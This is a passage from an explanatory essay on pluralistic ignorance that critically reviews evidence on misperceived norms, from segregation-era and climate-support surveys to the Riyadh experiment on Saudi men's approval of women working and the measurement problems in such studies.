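Some of the differences between cultures follow almost directly from the model's assumptions, because a population that revises its views slowly will take longer to correct them. If every speed in the paternity leave example fell by half, the gap would peak in rounds 9 and 10 instead of 4 and 5, at nearly the same height. Gavrilets and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the links between tightness and these speeds on theoretical grounds rather than estimating them from data. They also gave tight and loose cultures the same penalty for speaking, although dissent probably carries a heavier penalty in a tight one.

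### A long transition or a permanent trap?

By the end of the long simulations run by Gavrilets and colleagues, pluralistic ignorance had disappeared. This contradicts the threshold account, in which people who dislike a norm can go on misjudging one another indefinitely. Gavrilets and colleagues agree that a harmful old norm can survive permanently, but in their simulations the people who still followed it at the end had come to believe in it.

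The man who favors leave but speaks against it shows how this happens. Suppose everyone else at his firm opposes leave in public, and he revises his attitude at the speeds used in the table. His attitude falls from 0.4 to 0.12 after one round and to −0.10 after two, so he now opposes leave sincerely, if weakly. If many of his colleagues began with the same hidden sympathy, their attitudes shift in the same way, and their mistaken belief that the firm opposes leave becomes true.

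A perception gap can close because people learn what others actually think, or because they move toward the view they wrongly attributed to others, as the men in Prentice and Miller's semester study did.

The threshold account and the newer model differ on whether private attitudes shift toward the norm. Gavrilets and colleagues also analyzed a simpler version of their model, in which attitudes stay fixed and everybody takes the group's public behavior as its opinion, and found that pluralistic ignorance can last forever. The threshold account may therefore be right about people who cannot talk themselves into a custom, perhaps because it plainly hurts them, and the newer model about matters where habit shapes taste. The difference is important to anyone hoping to change a norm, because an honest poll after fifty years could reveal a hidden majority against it if attitudes stay fixed, but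 that majority may have disappeared if attitudes shift.

The gap disappears in the simulations partly because everyone can observe the whole population. When Gavrilets and colleagues had simulated people observe mainly their own contacts, pockets of pluralistic ignorance could persist. *The evolution of pluralistic ignorance* describes another possibility, in which individuals overcome the error by the end of a series of interactions but fall back into it at their next meeting. This pattern seems to fit a committee or a new class of students better than a whole country.

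Even a temporary error may last a very long time. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that politically engaged people come across material about abortion every week or month. At that pace, 500 rounds of the model would take 10 to 40 years, and 25,000 rounds would take roughly 500 to 2,000 years. People may have 5 to 10 chances a day to recycle, so 25,000 rounds would take only 7 to 14 years. For issues that people encounter rarely, the model's transition period could last longer than a lifetime.

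### White Americans and segregation

The best-known evidence of a lag is the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman's 1975 analysis of surveys from the last years of legal segregation. Nate McCallister gives the figures secondhand in *Pluralistic Ignorance*, a 2021 post on a marketing blog. In the Deep South, 32% of white people favored segregation, but 61% believed most did. Nationally, about 20% favored it, but nearly half thought most did.

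In the Deep South, 61% of white people wrongly believed that most others favored segregation, while 32% favored it themselves. Even if every supporter held that belief, at least 29% of white people did not favor segregation but thought most others did. The 29-point difference is not a perception gap, because the 61% is the share of people who misjudged the majority, not an average estimate of support.

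Sniderman and Tetlock (1986) wrote in *Symbolic Racism* that Americans often overestimated support for strict segregation by a factor of two or more. They also wrote that people frequently failed to notice when racial intolerance declined, especially if they were intolerant themselves. The model accounts for both observations because in it everyone's beliefs about others lag behind the change, and people who still hold the old attitude also project it onto others.

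The direction of the error fits too, since white Americans' attitudes had been changing for decades and their estimates resembled earlier opinion. But the threshold account predicts the same error wherever segregation remained the visible practice. In the Detroit area, the share of white people who said a Black neighbor would not disturb them rose from 40% in 1958 to 79% in 1976, without a matching fall in residential segregation. *Barriers to the Racial Integration of Neighborhoods*, a report on a 1976 study there, gave white people's ignorance of one another's changing values as one reason. A white homeowner in Detroit could infer that his neighbors were hostile to integration from who lived on his street, without relying on outdated memories.

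The surveys also cannot rule out the suspicion that Katz and Allport had about their students. If some white respondents exaggerated their tolerance to an interviewer, their low estimates of other white people's tolerance may have been more accurate than they look.

Lag also cannot explain every case. Korte's Vassar students overestimated their peers' liberalism. Outdated beliefs would produce that error only if the students had been growing more conservative, which seems unlikely at an American college around 1970. Korte's loud liberal minority is a better explanation.

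### The climate survey

Gavrilets and colleagues cite a comparison of 55 countries as possible support for their account of tight and loose cultures. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) made the comparison in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* by combining two existing sets of surveys. One measured how tight each country's culture was. The other asked roughly 60,000 people whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many of 100 other respondents in their country they thought would. On average, people underestimated others' willingness by 28 percentage points, ranging from 11 points in the United Kingdom to 43 in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

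Gavrilets and colleagues summarize the study as finding more pluralistic ignorance in looser countries. They suggest that the surveys may have caught loose cultures near the early peak and tight ones during a slower adjustment. But in the simple comparison, people in tighter countries underestimated one another by more, about 3.6 points for each step on the tightness scale, although the 90% interval ran from 9.1 points more to 1.9 points less.

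Geiger and colleagues noticed that people in tighter countries were also more willing to give, which left more room to underestimate them. After accounting for actual willingness, they found that estimates of others' willingness were about 3 points lower for each step toward looseness, with a step being roughly the difference in tightness between Algeria and Hungary. The uncertainty interval for this result also included zero, and the analysis was exploratory.

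Adjusting for support is defensible, because comparing countries with similar support roughly compares them at the same stage of change. But the simulations measure the unadjusted gap between attitudes and beliefs. The model can also accommodate either result from a single survey, since if loose countries had shown the smaller gap, one could have said that they were already past their peak.

Gavrilets and colleagues' other examples have a similar problem. In one set of surveys, people underestimated support for affirmative action in countries where most people approved of it and overestimated it where most did not. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the countries were near a tipping point, but the same pattern would appear if people were unsure and guessed near the middle.

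Testing the model requires surveying the same populations over many years about their own attitudes and their estimates of others' attitudes. If the model is right, the gap between the two should rise and then fall, with an earlier and higher peak in loose cultures. The most informative places would be those where private attitudes have stopped changing but people still follow the old norm in public. The gap there should stay open if the threshold account is right and shrink if Gavrilets and colleagues are right.

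## How common the error is, and how much is measurement error

Most of the studies described so far were run by researchers who expected to find people misjudging one another, so the studies can't show how common the error is. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) collects field studies, mainly in economics, that asked people about others for any reason. Its 81 studies cover 434 beliefs, on subjects from tax evasion in Uruguay to the moral values of American liberals. A guess counted as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. More than half of respondents guessed correctly on only a fifth of the beliefs, and over three quarters guessed wrong on more than 30% of them.

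The one-in-five figure is weaker evidence of misperception than it sounds. If guesses follow a bell curve centered on the truth, and the test uses the standard deviation of those guesses, only 38% fall within half a standard deviation of the truth. The group then fails the test even though its members' errors cancel out. The beliefs that over three quarters of people got wrong are stronger evidence, because if those guesses also follow a bell curve, their average must have missed the truth by nearly a full standard deviation. Bursztyn and Yang also warn that researchers may be more likely to publish a study when it finds a misperception.

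Pluralistic ignorance requires people to err in the same direction, and in most of these cases they tended to. For each case, Bursztyn and Yang took the shares of people who overestimated and underestimated the truth, and divided the larger share by the smaller. The ratio was above 1.5 in about 80% of cases. In almost half, it was above 2.5, which means that more than 71% of those who erred did so in the same direction. In the United States, 11 times as many people overestimated the share of immigrants as underestimated it.

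But the worst errors in the review mostly fall outside pluralistic ignorance, which means misjudging what one's own group thinks. An American who misjudges the number of immigrants, for example, is making a different kind of error. Eight of the papers asked people about both their own group and another one, usually Democrats and Republicans. People tended to judge their own group more accurately, and their errors about it were less lopsided.

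In the 17 papers that recorded respondents' own views or behavior, people usually thought members of their own group resembled them. Among Swiss university students, for example, donating to a charitable fund had a correlation of 0.38 with the share of other students they thought donated. The correlation was negative when people judged a rival group, because they assumed its members were their opposites. Seeing one's own group as similar to oneself is called false consensus, and it can exist alongside a collective error, as in the invented fraternity house.

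### The climate surveys

The largest body of evidence on how people judge their own society concerns climate change. In 2021 and 2022, Gallup asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many of their compatriots would. In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, Andre and colleagues (2024) report that 69% were willing, but that the average guess for compatriots was 43%. Geiger and colleagues' comparison of tight and loose cultures is based on the same two questions.

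The average guess was too low in every country. Among people who answered both questions, 71% were willing and the average guess was again 43%, so the gap was slightly larger. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026), which is mainly about AI predictions of the gap, gives every country equal weight and also finds an underestimate of about 29 points.

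An average can't show whether people think they are outnumbered, but Andre and colleagues also report that only 30% of respondents worldwide thought at least half of their compatriots were willing to give. In 114 countries most people were willing, and in all of these except Mongolia, Myanmar and Uzbekistan, most respondents thought that fewer than half were. Taken at face value, these answers meet both the strict and the looser definitions of pluralistic ignorance.

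In 2022 Gregg Sparkman, Nathaniel Geiger and Elke Weber reported that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average guesses of that support were between 37% and 43%.

People who work in politics underestimate public support for climate action at least as much as the public does. Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds* describes a survey of people attending the United Nations Environment Assembly, who underestimated global support about as much as the general public did. For *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues (2026) received answers from 1,599 German politicians or their offices. The respondents' average guess of the share of Germans who would give 1% of their income was about 15 percentage points lower than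 the public's.

### Guesses pulled toward the middle

People who are unsure of a percentage tend to give a moderate one. Someone who has never met a Cambodian American may reasonably suspect that his acquaintances are unrepresentative, and guess that the group's share of the population is well above the true figure of about 0.07%. The same caution makes people underestimate very large groups. If 90% of a group supports something, cautious guesses will produce a perception gap even when nothing about the subject has misled anyone.

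Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, describe this pull with a formula. It uses odds, meaning the share of people who have some trait divided by the share who don't:

log odds of the guess = γ × log odds of the truth + (1 − γ) × log odds of a typical share

People report the true share if γ (gamma) is 1, and the typical share regardless of the truth if it is 0. Landy and colleagues applied the formula to a survey in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated how many people in their country were immigrants, Christians, over 65 and so on. People overestimated small groups and underestimated large ones in 95 of 98 cases. Their guesses differed from the true figures by about 17 percentage points, but from the formula's predictions by only 6.

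The formula also changes how to interpret errors that commentators often blame on fear or news coverage. In every country in that survey, people overestimated the immigrant population, sometimes by a factor of eight, but in most countries their guesses were lower than the formula predicts for a group of that size. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of explanation to Americans' overestimates of minorities.

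The table compares the formula with some actual guesses. It sets the typical share at 50% and γ at 0.25, a value that roughly fits American guesses collected by the polling firm YouGov.

| What people estimated | True or reported share | Formula's prediction | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender adults in the United States | 0.6% | 22% | 21% |
| Gay and lesbian adults in the United States | 3% | 30% | 30% |
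| Young married Saudi men who approve of women working | 87% | 62% | 63% |
| People worldwide who would give 1% of their income | 69% | 55% | 43% |
| Egyptians who would give 1% of their income | 31% | 45% | 27% |

The Saudi men's average guess is almost exactly what the pull alone would produce, so the 24-point gap doesn't by itself show that Saudi men have any special misconception about one another.

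The climate guesses are harder to explain in this way. A pull toward 50% cannot explain why the average guess was 43% when 69% of respondents were willing to give. Even if everyone had known nothing and answered 50%, the average guess would have been only 19 points too low, rather than 26. In 11 countries, including Egypt, Japan and the United States, fewer than half of respondents were willing to give. The pull should have made guesses too high there, but in all 11 they were too low.

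A pull toward a lower number would fit the guesses better. In 2026 Kevin Tiede and colleagues published five surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes the first. In it, 37% of participants said they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, and 4% did when given the chance. On average, participants guessed that 34% had said yes and that 23% had donated.

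A typical share of about 33% and a γ of about 0.2 reproduce both of those guesses. The same values predict an average guess of 40% in the worldwide survey, close to the actual 43%. This is only a rough check, since two guesses are enough to fix two unknowns, but it suggests that people may start by assuming that about a third of others will do something for the climate.

It is unclear whether that starting point is itself a mistake about other people. Landy and colleagues note that shares should in principle average 50%, because every group can be paired with everyone outside it. Someone who starts from a third when asked about climate donations may therefore have a low opinion of others' generosity, which is close to what researchers mean by pluralistic ignorance. Or they may be used to hearing about minorities and so give low numbers to any question of this kind.

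Researchers could tell these apart by reversing the question and asking how many of 100 people would refuse to give. People who really expect 43 to give should answer 57, but people who favor low numbers should answer well below that. Bursztyn and Yang mention a similar study in which Alberto Alesina and colleagues asked about both highly educated and poorly educated immigrants. Respondents underestimated immigrants' education in both versions of the question, so a preference for low numbers could not explain their error.

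Bursztyn and Yang also looked for signs of the pull across their whole collection. If it caused most errors, people should be more accurate, and their errors less lopsided, when the truth is near the middle of the scale. They found neither pattern. Their collection contains many political opinions, whereas Landy and colleagues studied the sizes of population groups, so the pull may matter more for some subjects than for others.

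Where the pull does occur, its importance depends on whether it affects what people believe or only the number they give. A man may sense correctly that nearly all his friends agree with him, but say "about 65%" because he is bad at percentages. His answer creates a perception gap that has no effect on his life. If he gives the same answer because he is unsure how many of his friends agree, he may keep quiet in front of them.

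### What people say and what they would do

A perception gap also depends on the figure for actual support, which usually comes from what respondents say about themselves. Some may give the answer that sounds better, as in the surveys on segregation. According to Bursztyn and Yang, the Saudi study and others checked for this problem and found that it was not a major concern, but a study of social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic found that it mattered.

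Respondents who told a Gallup interviewer they would give 1% of their income didn't have to pay it. To check whether such answers reflect willingness to give, Andre and colleagues used data from an earlier American survey, reported in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2021). Participants in that survey divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity. Those who said they would give 1% of their income donated $81 more on average than those who said they wouldn't.

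The comparison shows that people who say yes tend to be more generous, but it does not show that 69% of the world would pay. If a third of those who said yes were exaggerating, the rest could still raise that group's average donation well above the other group's. Giving away money that a researcher has just provided is also easier than giving up part of one's salary every month.

In Tiede's first survey, participants underestimated by 3 percentage points how many others would promise to donate, but overestimated by 19 points how many would actually do it. Whether people appear slightly too pessimistic or far too optimistic about one another therefore depends on whether their estimates are compared with promises or donations. Tiede told Milligan that the two figures are not fully comparable, because more people might have donated with more time or a choice of charity.

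Vague questions cause a different problem. Gallup's question does not specify whether everyone else would pay too. A respondent might say yes for himself because he imagines a tax on everyone, then guess that few others would pay because he imagines a voluntary gift. Both answers could be accurate, and the researchers would still record a gap.

People may also picture different groups when they guess what others think. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026) points out that farmers and city dwellers may be exposed to only some of each other's views. A farmer who is asked about "people in your country" may think mainly of other farmers and judge their views correctly.

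Researchers, too, can compare guesses with the wrong group. Sevincer and colleagues asked 1,034 Germans online about giving 1% of their income and found that they underestimated one another's willingness by 14 percentage points. The same guesses were 41 points too low when compared with Gallup's finding that 68% of Germans were willing to give. These figures imply that only about 41% of the online sample were willing.

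That difference of 27 points is about as large as the worldwide perception gap. Germans may have become less willing to pay between the two surveys. They may also have been more reluctant to say no to Gallup's telephone interviewers than to a web page, or the online panel may have attracted different people. The comparison cannot separate these causes, but it shows why researchers should ask the same people, at the same time, for their own view and their guess about others' views.

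### Better ways to ask

One remedy is to pay people for accurate guesses, which gives them a reason to think carefully and not to exaggerate how bad others are. Bursztyn and Yang compared studies that paid with studies that didn't and found no systematic difference in how often people were wrong. This suggests that carelessness is not the main cause of the errors, though the studies differed in many other ways, so the evidence is weaker than an experiment that paid half its participants at random would provide. People who don't know the answer will still give moderate guesses even when paid for accuracy.

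Paying respondents for accurate guesses can also reward the wrong answer. Suppose that 69 of 100 people say they would pay a climate tax, but only 50 mean it. A respondent who correctly guesses that 50 would pay loses his reward if the researchers check his guess against the 69. They can avoid this by asking separately how many people said yes and how many would really pay. Someone who answers 69 and 50 is right about both. Someone who answers 43 to both underestimates both numbers, and someone who answers 69 and 30 knows what people say but underestimates how many mean it.

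To judge the second answer, researchers need an estimate of what people really think, and a list experiment can provide one. It lets people reveal a view without telling anyone that they hold it. Researchers randomly divide their sample into two groups and give the first a short list of harmless statements, such as:

- I own a bicycle.
- I drink coffee every day.
- I traveled abroad last year.

Each person reports only how many of the statements are true, not which ones. The second group gets the same list with one more statement, "I would pay a climate tax of 1% of my income." Because chance decided who got which list, the harmless statements should be true equally often in both groups. Any difference between the average counts must come from the added statement:

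share who would pay = average count with the statement − average count without it

If the averages are 2.10 and 1.60, the estimate is 0.50, or 50%. Suppose 69% say yes when asked directly and the average guess is 43%. The guess is then 26 points below the direct answer but 7 points below the list experiment's estimate. The other 19 points come from respondents who made themselves sound more generous.

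Protecting privacy this way makes the estimate less precise, because differences in who owns a bicycle or drinks coffee add noise. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 in their counts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question to 1,000 people. The true gap in this example, estimated at 7 points, could therefore be zero. Halving the margin would take four times as many people.

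The method also fails if the lists are badly chosen. Someone who counts none or all four of the statements on the longer list as true reveals whether he would pay the tax. Researchers therefore pick harmless statements that are rarely all true or all false for the same person. They must also assume that the added statement doesn't change how people count the others. Even a perfect list experiment removes only the fear of what an interviewer might think. Someone who wrongly believes he would pay the tax will still count that statement as true.

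### Which findings hold up

The evidence is weakest where members of a large majority underestimate its size but still know they are in the majority. Geiger and colleagues surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries about whether humans cause climate change. People underestimated how many others accepted this by amounts ranging from 7.5 points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil, where the actual shares were about 71% and 88%. The formula used in the table would produce gaps of 15 and 26 points in those two countries, so the pull toward the middle is more than enough to explain the result, including the larger gap in Brazil. More broadly, Tiede thinks general habits of estimation could explain part of what researchers have called pluralistic ignorance, according to the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published*.

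Sparkman and colleagues' result is much harder to dismiss as measurement error. Most Americans supported the policies, yet respondents' average guesses were well below half, which a pull toward 50% cannot explain. Supporting a policy is also an opinion rather than a promise to pay, so it matters less whether people do what they say. For socially desirable answers to explain the whole gap, at least 23 of every 100 Americans would have had to claim support for a policy they did not favor. That is possible but seems unlikely, because many Americans openly disagree on the subject.

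The worldwide survey is reliable about the direction of the error but not its size. People guessed too low even where the pull should have made them guess too high, and Sevincer and colleagues found the same in an online survey with no interviewer to impress. But the German gap could be 14 points or 41 depending on which survey supplies the actual figure, so 26 points is not a precise measure of the worldwide error. The result also concerns what people say they would give. In Tiede's surveys, people guessed too high about what others actually give, which undermines the stronger claim that people underestimate how much others will do for the climate.

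Bursztyn and Yang's general finding that people often misjudge others, and tend to err in the same direction, also held up when they checked it. It does not tell us how common pluralistic ignorance is, because the studies they collected mix judgments about one's own group with judgments about rivals and plain facts. The Saudi gap is no larger than uncertainty about percentages would produce, so the evidence that it is a real misperception has to come from whether men behave differently once they learn the true figure.

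## Saudi men's support for women's work, and tests in other countries

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) describes an October 2017 experiment in Riyadh that tested whether Saudi men act differently once they learn how many of their peers approve of women working.

Fewer than 15% of Saudi women aged 15 and over had jobs that year. By custom, a husband usually had the final say on whether his wife could work. The law had required a male guardian's permission until 2011, and many employers still asked for it.

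### The experiment in Riyadh

Bursztyn and colleagues recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35, all with smartphones and some college education. The men came to a hotel in groups of about 30, each drawn from one part of the city, and the average man knew 15 of the other 29. To encourage honest answers, the researchers turned every second chair to face the back of the room and identified each man's answers only by the last three digits of his phone number. They presented the study as a general survey about work, with questions on the minimum wage and unemployment benefits.

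Of these men, 87% thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, still a majority, but about three quarters of the men guessed too low. Both supporters and opponents underestimated support, but there was also false consensus, since supporters thought 18.7 of the other men agreed, on average, while opponents thought 13.4 did.

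The researchers then showed half the men, chosen at random, a chart of how many people in their session had agreed. Finally, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would email her links to jobs outside the home. Of the men who had seen the chart, 32.0% signed their wives up, compared with 23.5% of those who had not. If the chart had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

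If the men had really misjudged one another, the chart should have raised sign-ups most among those who had guessed too low. Among men who had guessed too low or exactly right, it raised sign-ups from 21% to 34%. Among those who had guessed too high, 31% signed up without the chart and 28% with it. These results fit the prediction, but only 126 men had guessed too high, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance (p = 0.115).

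### Three to five months later

The survey company telephoned the men again between January and March 2018, and the researchers could match 381 of them to their earlier answers. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the researchers reported.

| What the husband reported | Had not seen the chart (190 men) | Had seen the chart (191 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home since the experiment | 11 (5.8%) | 31 (16.2%) |
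| Wife had interviewed for one | 2 (1.1%) | 11 (5.8%) |
| Wife worked outside the home at the time of the experiment | 15 (7.9%) | 17 (8.9%) |
| Wife worked outside the home now | 14 (7.4%) | 18 (9.4%) |
| He would sign her up for driving lessons | 124 (65.3%) | 146 (76.4%) |

The chart clearly increased reported job applications and probably increased interviews, though only 13 women had job interviews. Employment hardly changed, with one more wife working outside the home in the group that had seen the chart and one fewer in the other group. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect on employment, because it could reliably detect only increases of about 8 percentage points or more, and an 8-point increase would have doubled the rate.

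The callers also asked each man how many of 30 randomly chosen residents of his neighborhood would agree that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Men who had not seen the chart guessed 44% on average, and men who had seen it guessed 57%. So months later, the chart still affected what men believed about people who had not been in the hotel room with them.

The men's 44% guess for their neighbors is surprisingly low, since they had guessed 63% for the others in their session. They may have thought that older or less educated neighbors were more conservative than the young men at the hotel, and this time nobody paid them for accuracy. The researchers did not survey the neighbors, so their actual level of support is unknown. Unlike the 63% guess, the 44% guess gives some support to the economist S Anukriti's remark that a Saudi man will probably guess that most of his neighbors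 disapprove.

### Were the men honest about their own views?

Some of the 87% may have claimed to be more liberal than they were. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran an anonymous online survey of about 1,500 married men across the country in early 2018. When asked directly, 82% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. A list experiment, in which people report how many statements they agree with but not which ones, put support at 80%. The list estimate could easily be off by 9 points, since each half of the survey had about 730 men, but it gives no sign that many men were pretending.

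The men in the national survey underestimated support by 25 points on average, and 92% of them guessed too low. The researchers asked half the sample to guess how other men had answered and the other half to guess what other men privately thought. The two groups' guesses were almost the same, so the men did not seem to assume that others would lie in the survey.

A third survey, of 703 men in early 2020, gives better evidence that the misjudgment did not come only from trouble with percentages. Actual support was 84%. Men who discussed the subject very often with male friends and relatives guessed 80%, but those who discussed it rarely guessed 41%, and those who discussed it very rarely guessed 44%. The last two groups were 59% of the sample. Uncertainty can lower a guess from 84% toward 50%, but it should not lower it below 50% unless people start by assuming that most others disapprove.

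It is less clear that silence caused the error. Men who talk often may learn what their friends think, but a man who expects disapproval has reason to avoid the subject. Both could be true, in which case the error would discourage the conversations that might correct it.

### Other explanations for the effect

The extra job applications may have come partly from the job service. Men who saw the chart were more likely to sign their wives up, and those wives then received job advertisements every week. At most, this could explain as many extra applications as there were extra sign-ups, or about 8.5 percentage points. Applications rose by 10.4 points, so the service could explain most of the increase and, allowing for chance, perhaps all of it. The chart would still be the original cause, but it would have worked by getting men to accept one practical offer, not by changing how they treated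 their wives' work over several months.

The data on applications and interviews also rely on what husbands reported over the phone. A man who has learned that his neighbors approve of working women may be more willing to mention that his wife applied for a job, or to exaggerate. The answers about driving lessons are even weaker evidence because they were hypothetical.

The chart may have changed some men's own views on women working, as well as correcting their beliefs about other men's views. A man might reconsider when he learns that nearly everybody in the room disagrees with him. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own opinions again, but they found the same effect among men who already supported women working and so did not need persuading. Among the 65 opponents, the chart raised sign-ups by 11 points, but with so few men this could be chance. An opponent might also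 have signed his wife up without changing his mind, because he expected less criticism.

Perhaps the most important limit is in the question itself, since a man can believe that women should be allowed to work and still not want his own wife to do so. Even after seeing the chart, 68% of the men chose a $5 gift card over the job service. Some of their wives may not have wanted a new job, and about two thirds of all the wives already had one, mostly done from home, such as answering customers' calls. But the gap between 87% approval and 32% sign-ups suggests that fear of what the neighbors would think was only one of several reasons so few women worked outside the home.

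### Telling women what men think

In early 2020 Bursztyn and colleagues ran another experiment, this time with 291 women who were looking for work. A Saudi survey company offered them a one-day job interviewing people, either by telephone from home for 200 riyals or in a shopping mall for 240 riyals plus transportation. The company told all the women that it supported Vision 2030, a government program that encourages women to work. It also told a randomly chosen half that 82% of young married men in a national survey thought women should be allowed to work outside the home.

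Of the women who heard the survey result, 33% chose the mall, compared with 18% of those who did not hear it. The company's records show that 27% and 15%, respectively, turned up to do the work there. These results are more convincing than the husbands' reports because they don't rely on anybody's memory or honesty, and they concern actual paid work outside the home.

The experiment's results are less informative about pluralistic ignorance. The researchers did not ask the women beforehand what they thought men believed, so nobody knows how many had underestimated men's support. An employer that mentions such a survey just before offering two jobs may also seem to be hinting at which one it prefers. The experiment shows that a sentence about men's opinions can change women's decisions about a day's work, but it does not show whether it would affect their choice of a permanent job.

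Saudi Arabia was changing quickly during these studies. The government had recently announced that women would be able to drive, and *A Family of Norms* (Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang, 2023) reports that the share of women in the labor force rose from 17.4% in 2017 to 23.2% in 2019. The reforms cannot explain the differences between the groups in these experiments, because all the participants lived through the same changes. But the correction may have worked only because jobs were becoming available, since a man who learns that his neighbors approve can do little if no one will hire his wife.

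Alkhuzam and colleagues suggest that the rapid reforms also caused the misjudgment, because people had not noticed how much opinion around them had changed. But in 2010 and 2011 the Arab Barometer, a regular opinion survey in Arab countries, found that 77% of Saudi men thought a married woman could work outside the home if she wished. Men's approval was therefore high well before the reforms, which casts some doubt on this explanation. If estimates in 2017 lagged behind a change in opinion, that change had happened years earlier. Men may instead have judged one another's views by how few women they saw at work.

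### Students at King Saud University

In *Information and Social Norms* (2020), Aloud, Al-Rashood and colleagues looked for a similar error among women. In 2018 they surveyed 971 female undergraduates at King Saud University in Riyadh. Women in the control group put their own chance of working at age 25 at 68% on average, but students thought their peers' average answer was 53%.

Before giving their own plans, some students read that women at the university had reported an 80% chance of working at age 25. This raised the share who put their own chance at 70% or more from 52% to 61%. Their expected chance of working full time rose by 5 percentage points from 44%. Their average expected chance of working at all rose by only about 2.5 points, which could be random variation.

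The 80% figure in the message was inaccurate, however. It came from about 80 students who had attended focus groups, and the control group's answers suggest that the true average was nearer 68%. The students' estimate of their peers was about 15 points below that average, but 27 points below the figure in the message. The message also included the average wage of female graduates and details of a government program for job seekers. The wage information probably mattered little, because although almost all the students had underestimated the average wage, learning it did not raise the pay they expected for themselves.

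Aloud and colleagues expected family pressure to weaken the effect. They gave another group the same message and then asked whether the students would like to share their answers with their parents. The effect was at least as large in this group. These students also became more likely to expect a job in education, which many Saudis consider especially suitable for women. Thinking about their parents seems to have influenced what kind of work they planned but not whether they planned to work. The survey recorded only what students expected minutes after reading the message, so it does not show whether more of them later found jobs.

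Alkhuzam and colleagues surveyed 477 students at the same university three times in 2020, this time including men. They asked about women's right to work and how mothers' work affects their families. Like the men in Riyadh, students overwhelmingly thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, and they underestimated how many others agreed. But only 14% of the men and 23% of the women rejected the claim that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job. Only 24% of the men and 35% of the women rejected the claim that a preschool child is likely to suffer if the mother works.

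Students judged one another fairly well on these family questions, and when they were badly wrong, they mostly overestimated how relaxed others were about working mothers. The same students underestimated support for women's right to work, so whether Saudi society appears more liberal than its members think depends on which question researchers ask.

In the last survey, the researchers showed half the students how many of their peers supported women's right to work. This did not change the students' expectations about their own careers or the amount they would give up for help writing a résumé. One reason may be that there was little room for improvement, since students who had not seen the figures already gave themselves an 83% chance of working at age 25.

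Alkhuzam and colleagues suggest instead that worries about family life outweighed the good news about women's rights. They say the Riyadh correction worked mainly for men without children. Bursztyn and colleagues describe their own data more cautiously, reporting no striking difference between men with and without children, although some effects looked weaker among fathers.

Seeing the figures also affected students' guesses about a question the figures did not cover. Students who had seen them guessed that 79% of men at the university thought a preschool child suffers when the mother works, while the others guessed 71%. Nearly all of this difference came from male students. The researchers' explanation is that these students wanted to believe few women would compete with them for jobs, so when they learned that women's work had wide support, they found another reason to expect mothers to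 stay at home.

This explanation is ingenious, but nobody measured what the men wanted to believe. The researchers call the change a negative spillover, which it would be if it discouraged women from working. But the change did not clearly make the guesses less accurate. In the first survey, 76% of male students had said that a preschool child would suffer, so the guess of 79% was slightly closer to the actual figure than the guess of 71%.

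### Evidence from other countries

People in other countries also underestimate support for women's work. In 2023 Bursztyn and four other economists published a survey of 60 countries with about 80% of the world's population. *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?*, by Iversen, Barooah and colleagues, summarizes its findings. Most men and most women in every country thought women should be free to work outside the home, but people commonly underestimated this support, especially men's. In some countries, including Jordan and Algeria, the share of women who approved was more than 30 percentage points higher than the share of men.

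The survey shows that the error is widespread, though not large everywhere. In Indonesia, 59% of men and 73% of women supported women's right to work outside the home, and people underestimated these shares by only 6 and 8 points. Iversen and colleagues also doubt that a national sample of modest size can describe norms in a country as varied as India. A man in one Indian state may misjudge the national average and still correctly judge the views of the people who would criticize him.

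Cameron, Contreras Suarez and Setyonaluri (2024), in *Leveraging Women's Views to Influence Gender Norms around Women Working*, tested the effect of correcting such misjudgments in Indonesian cities. In their first survey, respondents were nearly right about men's support for mothers of children under 12 working, which was 62%, but underestimated women's support, which was 76%, by about 9 points. So in a second survey of more than 4,000 people, the researchers told some participants about women's support, then let everyone choose between a shopping voucher and an online career course for the woman of the household. Among those told, 43% chose the course, compared with 34% of the others.

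The message had the same effect whatever people had believed beforehand. Even participants who had overestimated women's support became more likely to choose the course, although they learned that support was lower than they had thought. The message may have persuaded people by presenting women's work as something most women favor, or simply drawn their attention to the subject. This result and the uncertain difference between high and low guessers in Riyadh make it harder to be sure that such messages work by correcting a mistake.

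The Indonesian study also shows why it matters to offer people a real choice. The researchers asked a fifth of the participants which reward they would choose, but did not offer it. In this group, those most concerned with making a good impression were 28 percentage points more likely to pick the career course than those least concerned. When the reward was real, this concern made no significant difference. Relying on the hypothetical answers alone would also have hidden the effect of the information. This is a good reason to give more weight to the Saudi sign-ups than to what the men said about driving lessons.

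#### Men's housework in Ethiopia

While the men in Riyadh learned what others thought about their wives' work, a study in rural Ethiopia looked at work that men could do themselves. In *Stifled by Stigma?*, McGavock, Magnan and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 500 men in village savings groups whether it was acceptable for a man to collect firewood, look after a young child or wash his own clothes. Each man answered by secretly dropping a black or white chip into a bag, then circled figures on a card to show how many of the others he thought had said yes.

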